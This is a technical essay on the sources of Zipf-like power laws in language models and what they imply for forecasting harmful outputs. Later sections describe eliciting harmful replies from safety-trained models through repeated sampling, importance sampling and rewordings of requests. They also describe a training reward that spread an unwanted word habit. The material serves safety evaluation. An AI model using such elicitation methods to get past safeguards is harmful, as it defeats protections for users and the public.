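In the 1950s, Benoit Mandelbrot proposed that Zipf's law arises because speakers convey as much information as possible for a given average effort. The word probabilities that achieve this are proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the effort a word takes and β depends on the average effort available. If effort is measured by the number of letters and the most common words are the shortest, then for an alphabet of m letters the word at rank r takes an effort of about ln r/ln m, and its probability falls as r^(−β/ln m). Random typing produces the same result without saving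 effort, so the law is not evidence that speakers save effort. Defenders can reply that a random typist conveys nothing, and that real speakers may still be under pressure to save effort. The exponent also depends on β, so the argument needs a further reason for a value near 1.

The alternative closest to growth in cities is Zanette and Montemurro's model in *Dynamics of text generation with realistic Zipf distribution*. They start from the Simon process, which adds new words and repeats old ones. Its rank exponent cannot exceed 1, but many texts have a higher one. They therefore add new words less often as the text gets longer, so that the number of distinct words grows as t^ν, where t is the length of the text in words, and the rank exponent becomes 1/ν. They also make words that have occurred only once or twice more likely to be reused, which makes the frequencies of rare words fall faster,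 as in real books.

| Book | ν | Rank exponent 1/ν |
|---|---|---|
| *David Copperfield* | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| *Don Quixote* | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| *Aeneid* | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The model fits all three books well, but it has three parameters that Zanette and Montemurro chose separately for each book. The link between vocabulary growth and the rank exponent is also weak evidence for reuse because, as Dębowski explains, words drawn independently from a fixed Zipf-like distribution with rank exponent a above 1 also give a vocabulary that grows as t^(1/a). Word clustering would be a better test, because neither change adds the shared conditions that the Simon process lacks.

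### Phase transitions

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour as one setting varies, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated above a certain temperature. Near the critical point, where the change happens, many quantities follow power laws. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) argues that Zipf's law is, in a precise mathematical sense, a signature of a critical point.

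In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) looked for a phase transition in Pythia, an open model with 160 million parameters. They generated texts at different sampling temperatures, labelled each word with one of 18 parts of speech, and measured the correlation between proper nouns at different distances.

| Temperature | Correlation as distance increases | Text |
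|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | levels off above zero | repetitive |
| 1.0 | falls slowly, as about the −0.2 power of distance | closest to human text |
| 1.6 | falls faster | incomprehensible |

The correlation summed over all distances kept growing with text length at temperatures below about 1 but levelled off at higher ones. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that the model has a phase transition near a temperature of 1 and that natural language is probably critical.

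The experiment is good evidence of an abrupt change in correlations, but weaker evidence about the cause of Zipf's law. Correlations between parts of speech are a different property from word frequencies, and Mikhaylovskiy found that the temperature at which frequencies best fit a power law varies between models. Training also fits a model to human text at a temperature of 1, so inheritance would also explain natural-looking text at that temperature.

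Nakaishi and colleagues also tested Pythia at earlier stages of training. After 0 and 16 training steps, the total correlation was nearly the same at every temperature, and the transition appeared only from about step 128. The model therefore learned the transition from human text. Language may well be critical, but even then the model's Zipf-like frequencies are inherited from that text.

A rank plot cannot show whether a critical point or a hidden variable produced Zipf's law. Schwab and colleagues obtained the law from hidden variables without tuning any parameter to a special value. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) finds that the rank plots of systems with a hidden variable change smoothly into those of systems that are critical because of their own interactions.

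### Testing a power law against a lognormal

Shuffling all the words in a book leaves its rank-frequency plot unchanged, so the plot contains no information about the order of the words, the topics that brought them together, or how their counts grew. It shows only the shape of the distribution, and even that is hard to determine by eye.

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. Fitting a line is also an unreliable way to estimate the exponent. For 10,000 artificial values with a true density exponent of 2.5, lines fitted to histograms gave exponents between 1.19 and 1.5. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend three steps instead of line fitting.

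1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, that is, find the value that makes the data most probable. For continuous data this is 1 + n/Σ ln(x/x_min), where the sum covers the n values of at least x_min. The best x_min is the one that makes the fitted law most similar to the data above it.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit each one again, and find how often its largest gap from its own fit exceeds the gap in the real data. If this happens in 10% of cases or fewer, reject the power law.
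3. Compare the power law with a lognormal that has also been fitted to the values above x_min. Add up ln p₁(x) − ln p₂(x) over the data, where p₁ and p₂ are the two fitted densities. A clearly positive total favours the power law and a clearly negative one the lognormal. If the total is small compared with its expected random variation, the data cannot decide.

Clauset and colleagues applied this method to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. They rejected the power law in seven, including earthquakes, wildfires and personal wealth. They found the power law truly convincing only for word counts in *Moby Dick*, although the comparison did not rule out a lognormal there. The comparison ruled out a lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads.

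The *Moby Dick* fit covers words that occur at least seven times and gives a density exponent of 1.95 ± 0.02. Newman's earlier estimate for the same book was 2.20. A power law has a finite mean only if this exponent is above 2, so the choice of method can change whether the fitted distribution has a finite mean.

The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters most beyond the range of the data. In a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and 16% of values above 10, 2.3% of values exceed 100 and 0.13% exceed 1,000. Under a power law that matches the percentages at 10 and 100, 0.33% exceed 1,000. In a sample of 1,000, about three values would exceed 1,000 under the power law and about one under the lognormal. The probability that a value exceeds a million is about 1 in 100,000 under the power law and 1 in a billion under the lognormal.

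The test can help distinguish multiplicative growth with a floor, which produces a power law, from multiplicative growth without one, which produces a lognormal. It cannot distinguish between different mechanisms that produce power laws.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Choosing between these mechanisms requires data on how groups change, or experiments on the model itself.

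| Observation | Expected if random growth produces the tail | Expected otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in each group's size over time | variance rises as the square of size in large groups, and changes accumulate from step to step | groups vary around lasting levels, or get new levels that do not build on the old ones |
| Shocks after removing movements common to all groups | large shocks specific to each group remain | the tail does not depend on such shocks |
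| Output with the model and data frozen | a tail that depends on continuing growth stops renewing itself | an inherited tail, or one from a fixed mixture of prompts, persists |
| Output within one topic or type of prompt | the tail remains | a tail caused by mixing topics or prompts disappears |

In the first test, researchers need to compare a group's size with its size one, ten and a hundred steps later, as well as measure how variance depends on size, because hidden variables can produce the same relation between variance and size. Under random growth, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio of later to earlier size at first increases in proportion to the number of steps. If each step instead brings an independent new rate, the variance is the same at every interval.

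Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin sampled finished models with a fixed set of prompts and still found Zipf-like token frequencies. This is fairly clear evidence that those frequencies do not depend on continuing changes in the models or their users. Past growth could still have produced them, just as a one-day census can show the result of centuries of urban growth. Words can also accumulate within a long reply while the model's parameters stay fixed, so the best samples are short, independent replies.

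The same experiment would be informative for harmful outputs. Testers could send a frozen model the same prompts every day and sample each reply independently. The daily counts of harmful replies should then vary no more than counts of independent events with fixed probabilities. If the counts in real use varied much more, the extra variance would have to come from changes in the prompts, the users or the model.

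Conditioning on topic or prompt works only if researchers define the groups without using the quantity they want to explain. Grouping prompts by subject, language or the user's stated purpose would be a fair test. If researchers instead grouped them by their measured rate of harmful replies, the tail within each group would disappear whatever its cause.

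## Where multiplicative growth could occur in a language model and its use

The third premise of the argument requires something in language models, or in the way people train and use them, to grow as cities do. To produce Zipf's law by this route, a process has to meet four requirements:

- Large groups grow by the same percentage on average as small ones.
- Growth varies at random, and each group has its own random factors.
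- A floor, an inflow or new entrants make up for groups that shrink to nothing.
- There are enough steps for the sizes to approach their stationary distribution.

Multiplicative growth could occur in phrases that recur within a text, a network's weights during training, behaviors that pass from one model to the next, and prompts or outputs that people and programs copy from one another.

### Repetition within a text

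Once a sentence has occurred in a text, a language model usually gives it a higher probability of occurring again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect in a model with 750 million parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens, fed the model 100 copies of each sentence in a row, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Sentences that were more probable to begin with levelled off at a high probability after only a few copies.

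*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that a single repeated token, not only a whole sentence, is enough to start the effect. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, found it in two models that listen and speak at the same time. They inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into a model's recent output. The more times they inserted it, the more often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. A penalty on recently used words, combined with a change to how the models store the conversation, cut the share of test runs with sustained repetition from 65% to 0% in one model and from 90% to 2.5% in the other.

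But the number of copies of a repeated sentence does not grow multiplicatively. A loop adds one copy at a time, so the next copy increases the total by 10% when there are ten and by 1% when there are 100. Multiplicative growth would require a sentence with 100 copies to gain new ones ten times as fast as a sentence with ten, which is impossible once the loop fills the whole text.

More copies of a word can even make it less likely. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Right after the repeated block, the probability rose and levelled off at around 20 copies in the three models tested. In a new sentence after the block, the probability typically rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30. All 13 models tested on new sentences showed a drop from the peak when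 Wang measured it word by word.

The length of a loop could have a heavy tail even though the number of copies grows by only one at a time. Suppose a loop that has continued n times continues again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability that it continues at least N times is then

1/2 × 2/3 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1),

which is Zipf's law with a tail exponent of 1. About one loop in 100 would last for 100 repeats, and one in 1,000 for 1,000.

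This rule can be interpreted as reinforcement or as inference. If an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, every red draw makes another red draw more likely. The same probabilities apply to a coin of unknown bias, if every bias is equally likely at the start. Each head is then evidence that the coin favours heads, but it does not change the coin. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes this equivalence and connects it to predicting the next symbol in a sequence. A model that only infers how repetitive a text is would therefore look as if each repeat reinforced the next. The power law would then come from mixing texts with different degrees of repetitiveness, not from growth.

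The ceiling that Xu and colleagues found would cut off this power law. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a 99% probability at the ceiling, the whole sentence has a 90% chance of recurring, and the loop lasts about nine more repeats on average. The loop's length then has an exponential tail. Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most likely token, the same loop would continue until the text reached its maximum length. This fits the finding in *Penalty Decoding* (2023) that self-reinforcement is strong under greedy decoding and weaker under random sampling.

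Loops are still common in some models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. At low temperature, 76% of responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped, as did 37% from a related model with 32 billion. Higher temperatures largely removed the loops.

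Pipis and colleagues also found that a model can repeat itself without self-reinforcement. They trained a small model on routes through a diagram with five equally likely branches from a central point. Under greedy decoding, the model kept choosing the same branches. Its second choice also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time. This reflected a lasting bias in the model, because greedy decoding never selects the second choice and so earlier selections could not have reinforced it. In a related experiment, they made one training example in 1,000 an endless loop. The probability of continuing a loop then rose towards 1 as the loop went on, so reinforcement can make an existing loop harder to leave.

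Repetition therefore does not meet the requirement of proportional growth. New conversations supply new entrants, and random sampling gives each text its own history, but a phrase soon reaches its ceiling or the text ends.

### Weights during training

A network's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and training adjusts them to reduce its errors. In stochastic gradient descent, a program picks a small random batch of examples, computes which change in the weights would reduce the error on that batch fastest, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction.

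The simplest case has one weight w, which predicts y from x as wx. If the error is ½(y − wx)² and the step size is γ, a step on one example gives

new w = w + γx(y − wx) = (1 − γx²)w + γxy.

This update has the same form as the Kesten process, An + B, with A = 1 − γx² and B = γxy. Because the example x is random, the current weight is multiplied by a random factor A, and adding B keeps the weight from settling at zero. Weights can be negative, so the Kesten condition becomes E[|A|^k] = 1.

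*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) showed that this kind of process can give weights a power-law tail under a broad class of training methods. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) studied linear regression, the many-weight version of the example above. It proved that the weights can have infinite variance even if the data have light tails, and that larger steps or smaller batches make the tail heavier.

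For example, suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With one example per step, E[A²] is 1 − 2γ + 3γ². This equals 1 when γ = 2/3, so the tail exponent is 2 and the weight's variance is infinite. At this step size, about one step in 12 has |A| above 1, and a run of such steps can make the weight very large. A step size of about 0.38 gives a tail exponent of 4 and a finite variance. With ten examples per batch, the exponent falls to 2 only when the step size reaches 5/3, because averaging over the batch makes A less variable.

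Training a language model differs from this example in several ways. The theory assumes a constant step size, while developers usually reduce it as training proceeds. The theory also assumes an endless supply of new data. According to *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the power law is only approximate with a finite data set, but the approximation improves as the data set grows. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that in a small GPT model the typical size of the random noise was proportional to the size of the gradient (the calculated rate of change of the error). This differs from noise proportional to the size of the weights.

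The stationary distribution in these proofs also describes results across many training runs of the same network, or over one very long run, not the spread of weights within one network at one moment. Each training step updates all the weights from the same batch, so their shocks are not independent, unlike the shocks to separate cities.

Measurements of trained networks do not match the simple theory either. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, report that the eigenvalues computed from each weight matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions, are heavy-tailed, but the individual weights are not. They conclude that the Kesten explanation, which two of them had developed in 2020, disagrees with observation because it predicts heavy tails in the weights themselves.

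Other work on language models also finds mostly bell-shaped weights. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted the weights of 12 models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the distribution typically stayed close to the normal shape it had at the start of training. Ding discarded the largest and smallest 10% of weights by magnitude before fitting, so the fits don't describe the tails. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) finds that the vast majority of weights look normally distributed, and attributes this to noise that hides their underlying distribution.

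Heavy-tailed eigenvalues can appear without random batches. In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, Liu (2026) trained small networks on the full data set at every step, which removes the noise from choosing batches. Heavy-tailed eigenvalues still appeared in many runs with Adam, a popular training method, but not in those with ordinary gradient descent.

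Even if the weights were heavy-tailed, the outputs need not be. Suppose one layer multiplies a signal by 2 and the next by 3. Multiplying by 2,000 and then by 0.003 gives the same output, although one weight is now very large. Liu proves a general version of this for networks made of two linear layers. If the layers multiply their inputs by matrices A and then B, replacing A with SA and B with BS⁻¹, for any invertible matrix S, leaves the product BA and therefore every output unchanged. But a suitable choice of S gives the first layer completely different eigenvalues.

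Output probabilities can also be heavy-tailed when the weights are not, because logits that follow a bell curve can produce a few very large probabilities and many tiny ones. A heavy tail across weights and a heavy tail across words or prompts describe different sets of numbers. Connecting them would require showing how a particular pattern in the weights changes the probabilities of particular outputs.

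### The growth of "goblin" in ChatGPT

Outputs can affect later models directly if developers reuse them in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an example in which the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, and of "gremlin" by 52%, after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The models mostly used such words in metaphors.

Goblin mentions later rose much more in "Nerdy", a personality users could select. They increased by 3,881.4%, to almost 40 times their earlier level, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (December to March), according to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*. The increase was 737.3% for Quirky and 452.9% for Cynical. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default personality from the same chart, and reports that mentions fell for Efficient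 and Professional.

OpenAI also found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as high in Nerdy as in all other responses combined. This ratio does not measure how fast mentions grew. The 175% and 3,881.4% growth figures cannot be combined, because the first covers all of ChatGPT and has an earlier baseline.

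OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces many responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones. One score, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to be higher for responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other responses to the same task. This was true in 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked. The company describes a feedback loop:

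1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain an unusual word.
3. The model uses that word more often in later training responses.
4. Developers reuse some of these responses as examples for the model to imitate.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

While a word is rare, a loop like this can produce roughly proportional growth. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions goblins, and each round of training doubles the odds of a mention. The share rises to about two in 1,000 after one round and four in 1,000 after two. After ten rounds, about half of all responses mention goblins, and growth must slow because the share cannot exceed 100%.

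The evidence for amplification is good, though OpenAI did not report a controlled comparison of models trained with and without the reward. A preference that OpenAI rewarded in one setting evidently spread to others. Goblin mentions rose in training samples without the Nerdy instructions by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data GPT-5.5 had been trained to imitate.

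None of this is evidence of random growth settling into a stationary distribution. The reward pushed goblin mentions in one direction, so their growth was not a series of random gains and losses around a mean near zero.

It is also unclear whether the random factors were specific to each group. In responses during training, use of the word grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. If we treat personalities as the groups, this suggests a factor common to both, which would leave their relative sizes unchanged. Between released models, however, the increase in use ranged from 64% for the default personality to 3,881.4% for Nerdy. Neither comparison shows how growth would vary from round to round if the reward did not favour the word.

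If we instead treat words as the groups, "goblin" is just one group, like a single city whose population grew quickly. OpenAI names a few other creatures that the models overused, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. To test for Zipf's law, researchers would need the frequencies of thousands of such words, including ones that became less common, over many rounds of training. OpenAI's account covers only a few releases, whereas the relaxation time is about 32 steps even when growth typically varies by 50% per step. A release can contain many rounds of training, but OpenAI does not report growth factors for each round.

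OpenAI also intervened by retiring the Nerdy personality in March, removing the reward that favoured goblins, and filtering examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid such words. Developers who suppress a habit once it becomes conspicuous remove the largest values and so cut off the tail that undisturbed growth would produce. However, Christoph Riedl, a professor of computer science at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies may not discover an unwanted behaviour until months after it has become part of training.

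### Training on model-generated text

Rare content often disappears when models train on the outputs of earlier models and no reward favours it. Researchers call this degradation "model collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises Shumailov and colleagues' account of two stages, in which rare content disappears first and the outputs later narrow to a small range that no longer resembles the original data. "Tail" in this literature means rare content, as it does in linguistics.

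*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the loss with a die. If ten rolls of a fair die include no 2, a new die made from the observed frequencies can never roll a 2. A particular face has a 16% chance of being missing from ten rolls, and there is a 73% chance that at least one face is missing. Each new die can lose more faces but never regain one.

For a rare phrase in a large body of text, this is the Galton-Watson process with a constant rate. Suppose a model reproduces, on average, the exact frequencies in its training text, and each generation produces as much text as the last. A phrase that occurs n times will occur about n times in the next generation, with a variance of about n. The mean growth is zero and the Taylor exponent is 1. A phrase that occurs once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation and about a 2% chance of surviving for 100 generations.

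The average number of occurrences stays the same in this example because the few surviving phrases become more common. But nothing replaces the lost phrases, and there is no shared random rate to spread out the sizes of large groups. If this continued, one phrase would eventually make up the whole text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the same outcome for models that train only on generated text.

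Sampling methods can speed this up. *ForTIFAI* (2025) explains that methods that favour likely text would over-represent common content even if the model had learned the original distribution perfectly. For example, suppose a model gives one of two answers 90% of the time and the other 10%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes these probabilities to about 98.8% and 1.2%. If a new model learns these frequencies and its users also sample at 0.5, the rarer answer falls to about 0.015%. This growth is not proportional, because the common answer gains and the rare one loses at every step.

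Adding human text to each new training set brings rare content back, but it also changes the kind of growth. Suppose human text makes up 10% of each training set and generated text the other 90%. Apart from sampling noise, a phrase's frequency in the next generation is 0.9 times its current frequency plus a constant inflow from human text. This has the Kesten form, but the multiplier A is never above 1, so the process pulls each phrase back towards its frequency in human text and does not create a power law. Any Zipf-like pattern in the result is inherited from the human text.

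Filtering generated text can also help. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a theoretical model in which a generator's past outputs return among its training examples. The methods behind its positive results resemble ones developers already use, such as data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering, but the paper also identifies conditions under which such methods can fail.

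In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, repeated retraining moved word frequencies away from Zipf's law. Collapse experiments like this one start from human text, which already follows the law, so they are a poor test of whether growth can create it.

The goblin case and model collapse both involve models learning from generated text, but selection had opposite effects on rare content. In the goblin case, a reward made a rare word common, while in model collapse, ordinary resampling and low temperatures tend to eliminate rare content. Training on generated text can therefore spread a harmful habit that a scoring system accidentally favours, but a rare one that nothing favours may disappear.

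### Prompts and outputs that users and agents copy

Copying text is the most direct counterpart to population growth. People share prompts that work well and can copy text many times a day. Agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, can also read and reuse text from other agents. A prompt with 1,000 users has more people to pass it on than a prompt with ten. A popular post or a software update can change how quickly all users of one prompt spread or abandon it. James and colleagues assume this kind of shared condition for cities. New prompts would act as entrants.

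The closest measurements are of outputs rather than prompts. *RAG Collapse* studies systems that search for documents and add them to a model's prompt, and finds that responses collapse when a model retrieves documents it wrote itself. In such a system, a model's earlier text can influence its later text without retraining. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes research in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. Copying could contribute to that similarity, but so could similar training data.

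Neither finding shows whether a prompt gains users in proportion to the number it already has. To test this, researchers would need to follow many prompts over time and count how often people or agents reuse each one. They would also need to include prompts that nobody adopted, since a sample of only famous prompts would make growth look faster than it usually is.

Even if copied prompts had Zipf-like popularity, random growth factors might not be the cause. Suppose the number of users of every prompt doubles each week, and a developer blocks half of all prompts each week, chosen at random. The share of prompts that survive long enough to double m times is 1/2^m, so doubling a threshold for the number of users halves the number of prompts that reach it. This is Zipf's law, even though every surviving prompt grows at the same rate and only the lifetimes are random. If the developer blocks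 three-quarters of the prompts each week instead, the tail exponent rises from 1 to 2.

The exponent in this example depends on how quickly developers respond to prompts compared with how quickly users copy them. Developers would probably block popular prompts sooner than obscure ones, which would make the tail lighter still. The number of possible users also limits growth. A large set of prompts with known start and end dates could show whether random lifetimes or random growth factors explain more of the differences in popularity.

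### Which requirements the candidates meet

| Candidate | Proportional growth | Random factors specific to each group | Floor, inflow or new entrants | Enough steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | no, because probabilities reach a ceiling | partly, because texts are sampled separately | yes, new texts | no |
| Weights in training | yes, in simplified theory | between training runs, but not within one network | yes, the additive term | possibly, if the step size stays constant |
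| Rewarded habits | roughly, while the habit is rare | not shown | yes, new habits | not shown |
| Unrewarded content in retraining | on average, under faithful sampling | no, mainly independent luck | only if new or human text enters | rarely |
| Copied prompts and outputs | plausible | plausible | yes, new prompts and outputs | plausible |

Training comes closest to meeting the mathematical requirements, but the heavy tail it predicts would be in the weights, and measurements don't find one there. Copying most resembles the growth of cities, but the measurements described above don't test its growth rates. The third premise could therefore hold for copied prompts and outputs, but it is unsupported for any quantity that would directly determine how often language models produce harmful outputs.

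## How harmful-output probabilities differ between prompts, and how deployment risk is forecast from them

Even for a fixed model, the probability of a harmful reply can differ by many orders of magnitude between prompts. These differences can produce a power law without any growth process. They also determine how much a developer can learn from a safety test of a thousand prompts about a deployment with a billion.

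### A power law from tasks of unequal difficulty

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem with probability p each time it tries. If its attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 10%, the chance that every attempt fails is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after 100. But researchers found that the failure rate averaged over a whole set of problems fell only as a power of k.

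Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the discrepancy to problems with very small success probabilities. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). If the density of p across problems behaves as Cp^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate after many attempts is

∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. The problems that still fail after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share of all problems is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, an average that follows a power law requires a density of this form. (Strictly, their power law is for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which almost equals the failure rate once failures are rare.)

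The beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), meets the condition with b = α. The table uses α = 1/2 and β = 1, so the average success probability is 1/3.

| Attempts | Failure rate when every attempt is at the same task | Failure rate when each attempt is at a new random task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 2.5 × 10^(−18) |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | about 10^(−176) |

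In the middle column, making 100 times as many attempts cuts the failure rate to about a tenth. Only 3.2% of tasks have a success probability below 1 in 1,000, but they account for 84% of the failures that remain after 1,000 attempts. In the last column, nothing is known in advance about the task, so every attempt has the same one-in-three chance of success and the failure rate falls exponentially. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) draws this distinction for attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

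Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on data from Pythia models, which had attempted 128 mathematics problems many times each. As attempts increased, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average across problems, and the success probabilities were concentrated near zero as the theory requires. They found the same pattern in most models' responses to 159 harmful prompts, where "success" means a harmful answer. Llama 3 8B was the exception, with an average failure rate that fell faster than any power law. The explanation accounts for this too, because the model eventually gave a harmful answer to every prompt and so had no group of prompts with success probabilities near zero.

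The model and tasks stay fixed in these experiments and the attempts are independent, so the power law doesn't come from growth. It comes from mixing tasks with different success probabilities, much as mixing coins with different biases produces Zipf's law. It is less clear why the probabilities have this particular spread. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who compile benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that power laws attract more attention than less interesting patterns. If so, the exponent depends partly on how the benchmark was compiled.

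*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that, with a finite set of prompts, the average follows the power law only until the hardest prompt dominates, and then declines exponentially. In the beta example, the hardest of 128 tasks would typically have a success probability of around 1 in 20,000, so the power law would last for tens of thousands of attempts.

A single beta distribution can also be the wrong shape. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found two clusters of harmful requests, some that succeeded on nearly every attempt and many that rarely did. A large share never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the fitted model had to include a group with a success probability of exactly zero, although 100 failures cannot rule out a small positive probability.

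### Why the exponent says little about deployment risk

The exponent b describes the prompts least likely to produce harm, but most harm in deployment comes from the prompts most likely to produce it. If β in the example were 1,000 instead of 1, the average failure rate would still eventually fall as k^(−1/2), but the average elicitation probability would drop from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2,001. A deployment that used a new random prompt for each reply would then produce 667 times fewer harmful outputs.

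To assess a deployment, researchers therefore need to know the upper end of the distribution and to measure probabilities too small to show up when each prompt is sampled only once.

### Ten thousand replies to each harmful request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested 313 harmful requests on five open models trained to refuse them. The requests were in plain language and used no tricks to get around safeguards. The researchers first generated one reply per request by greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1.0. Another model judged which replies were harmful.

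| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

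Errors by the judge could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, those errors alone would make 63% of requests appear to have produced at least one harmful reply. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. These mistakes matter much less for requests with dozens or hundreds of flagged replies than for those with only one.

Even 10,000 samples give only a rough estimate when harmful outputs are rare. If ten of them are harmful, the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. If none are harmful, the true probability could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

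### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a different distribution in which the rare event is common. Each sample gets a weight equal to its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. The average of these weights, counting harmless samples as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the probability of a harmful output under the original distribution.

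Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 samples, and a modified version gives one half the time. Among 500 replies from the modified version, about 250 are harmful. If each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, it gets a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 recovers the original probability of 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, it would take about 10,000 replies to get one harmful reply.

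The method works well only if the modified model produces the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. If it almost never produces a kind that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, but occasionally a reply with a very large weight will make it much too high. *Estimating Tail Risks* used the modified version that kept this error small, and its estimates mostly matched the results from 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts when asked leading but harmless questions. The method saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest. Because it requires access to a model's weights, outside auditors cannot apply it to most commercial models.

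### How much the wording matters

The same researchers had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

The highest of 25 estimates will tend to be an overestimate, because an estimate is more likely to rank first if its error is upward. But the difference between wordings also appeared when the researchers sampled directly from the models for 100 of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 samples for 11% of these requests with the original wording, and for 61% with the wording that had the highest estimate. The figure rose from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A test that uses one wording per request could therefore miss much of the risk.

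The researchers then tried to predict the riskiest prompt in a new set. If a share F of prompts has an elicitation probability of at most τ, and prompts are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F^n.

An estimate of F from 30% of the rewordings accurately predicted the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because the split was random and each request had 25 rewordings. Nearly every request in the second group therefore also had rewordings in the first, so the prediction almost never had to cover a new subject. The method also can't describe prompts rarer than any in the first group, which had about 2,300 prompts.

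### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues tackle the problem of prompts too rare to appear in a test. They begin by converting each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

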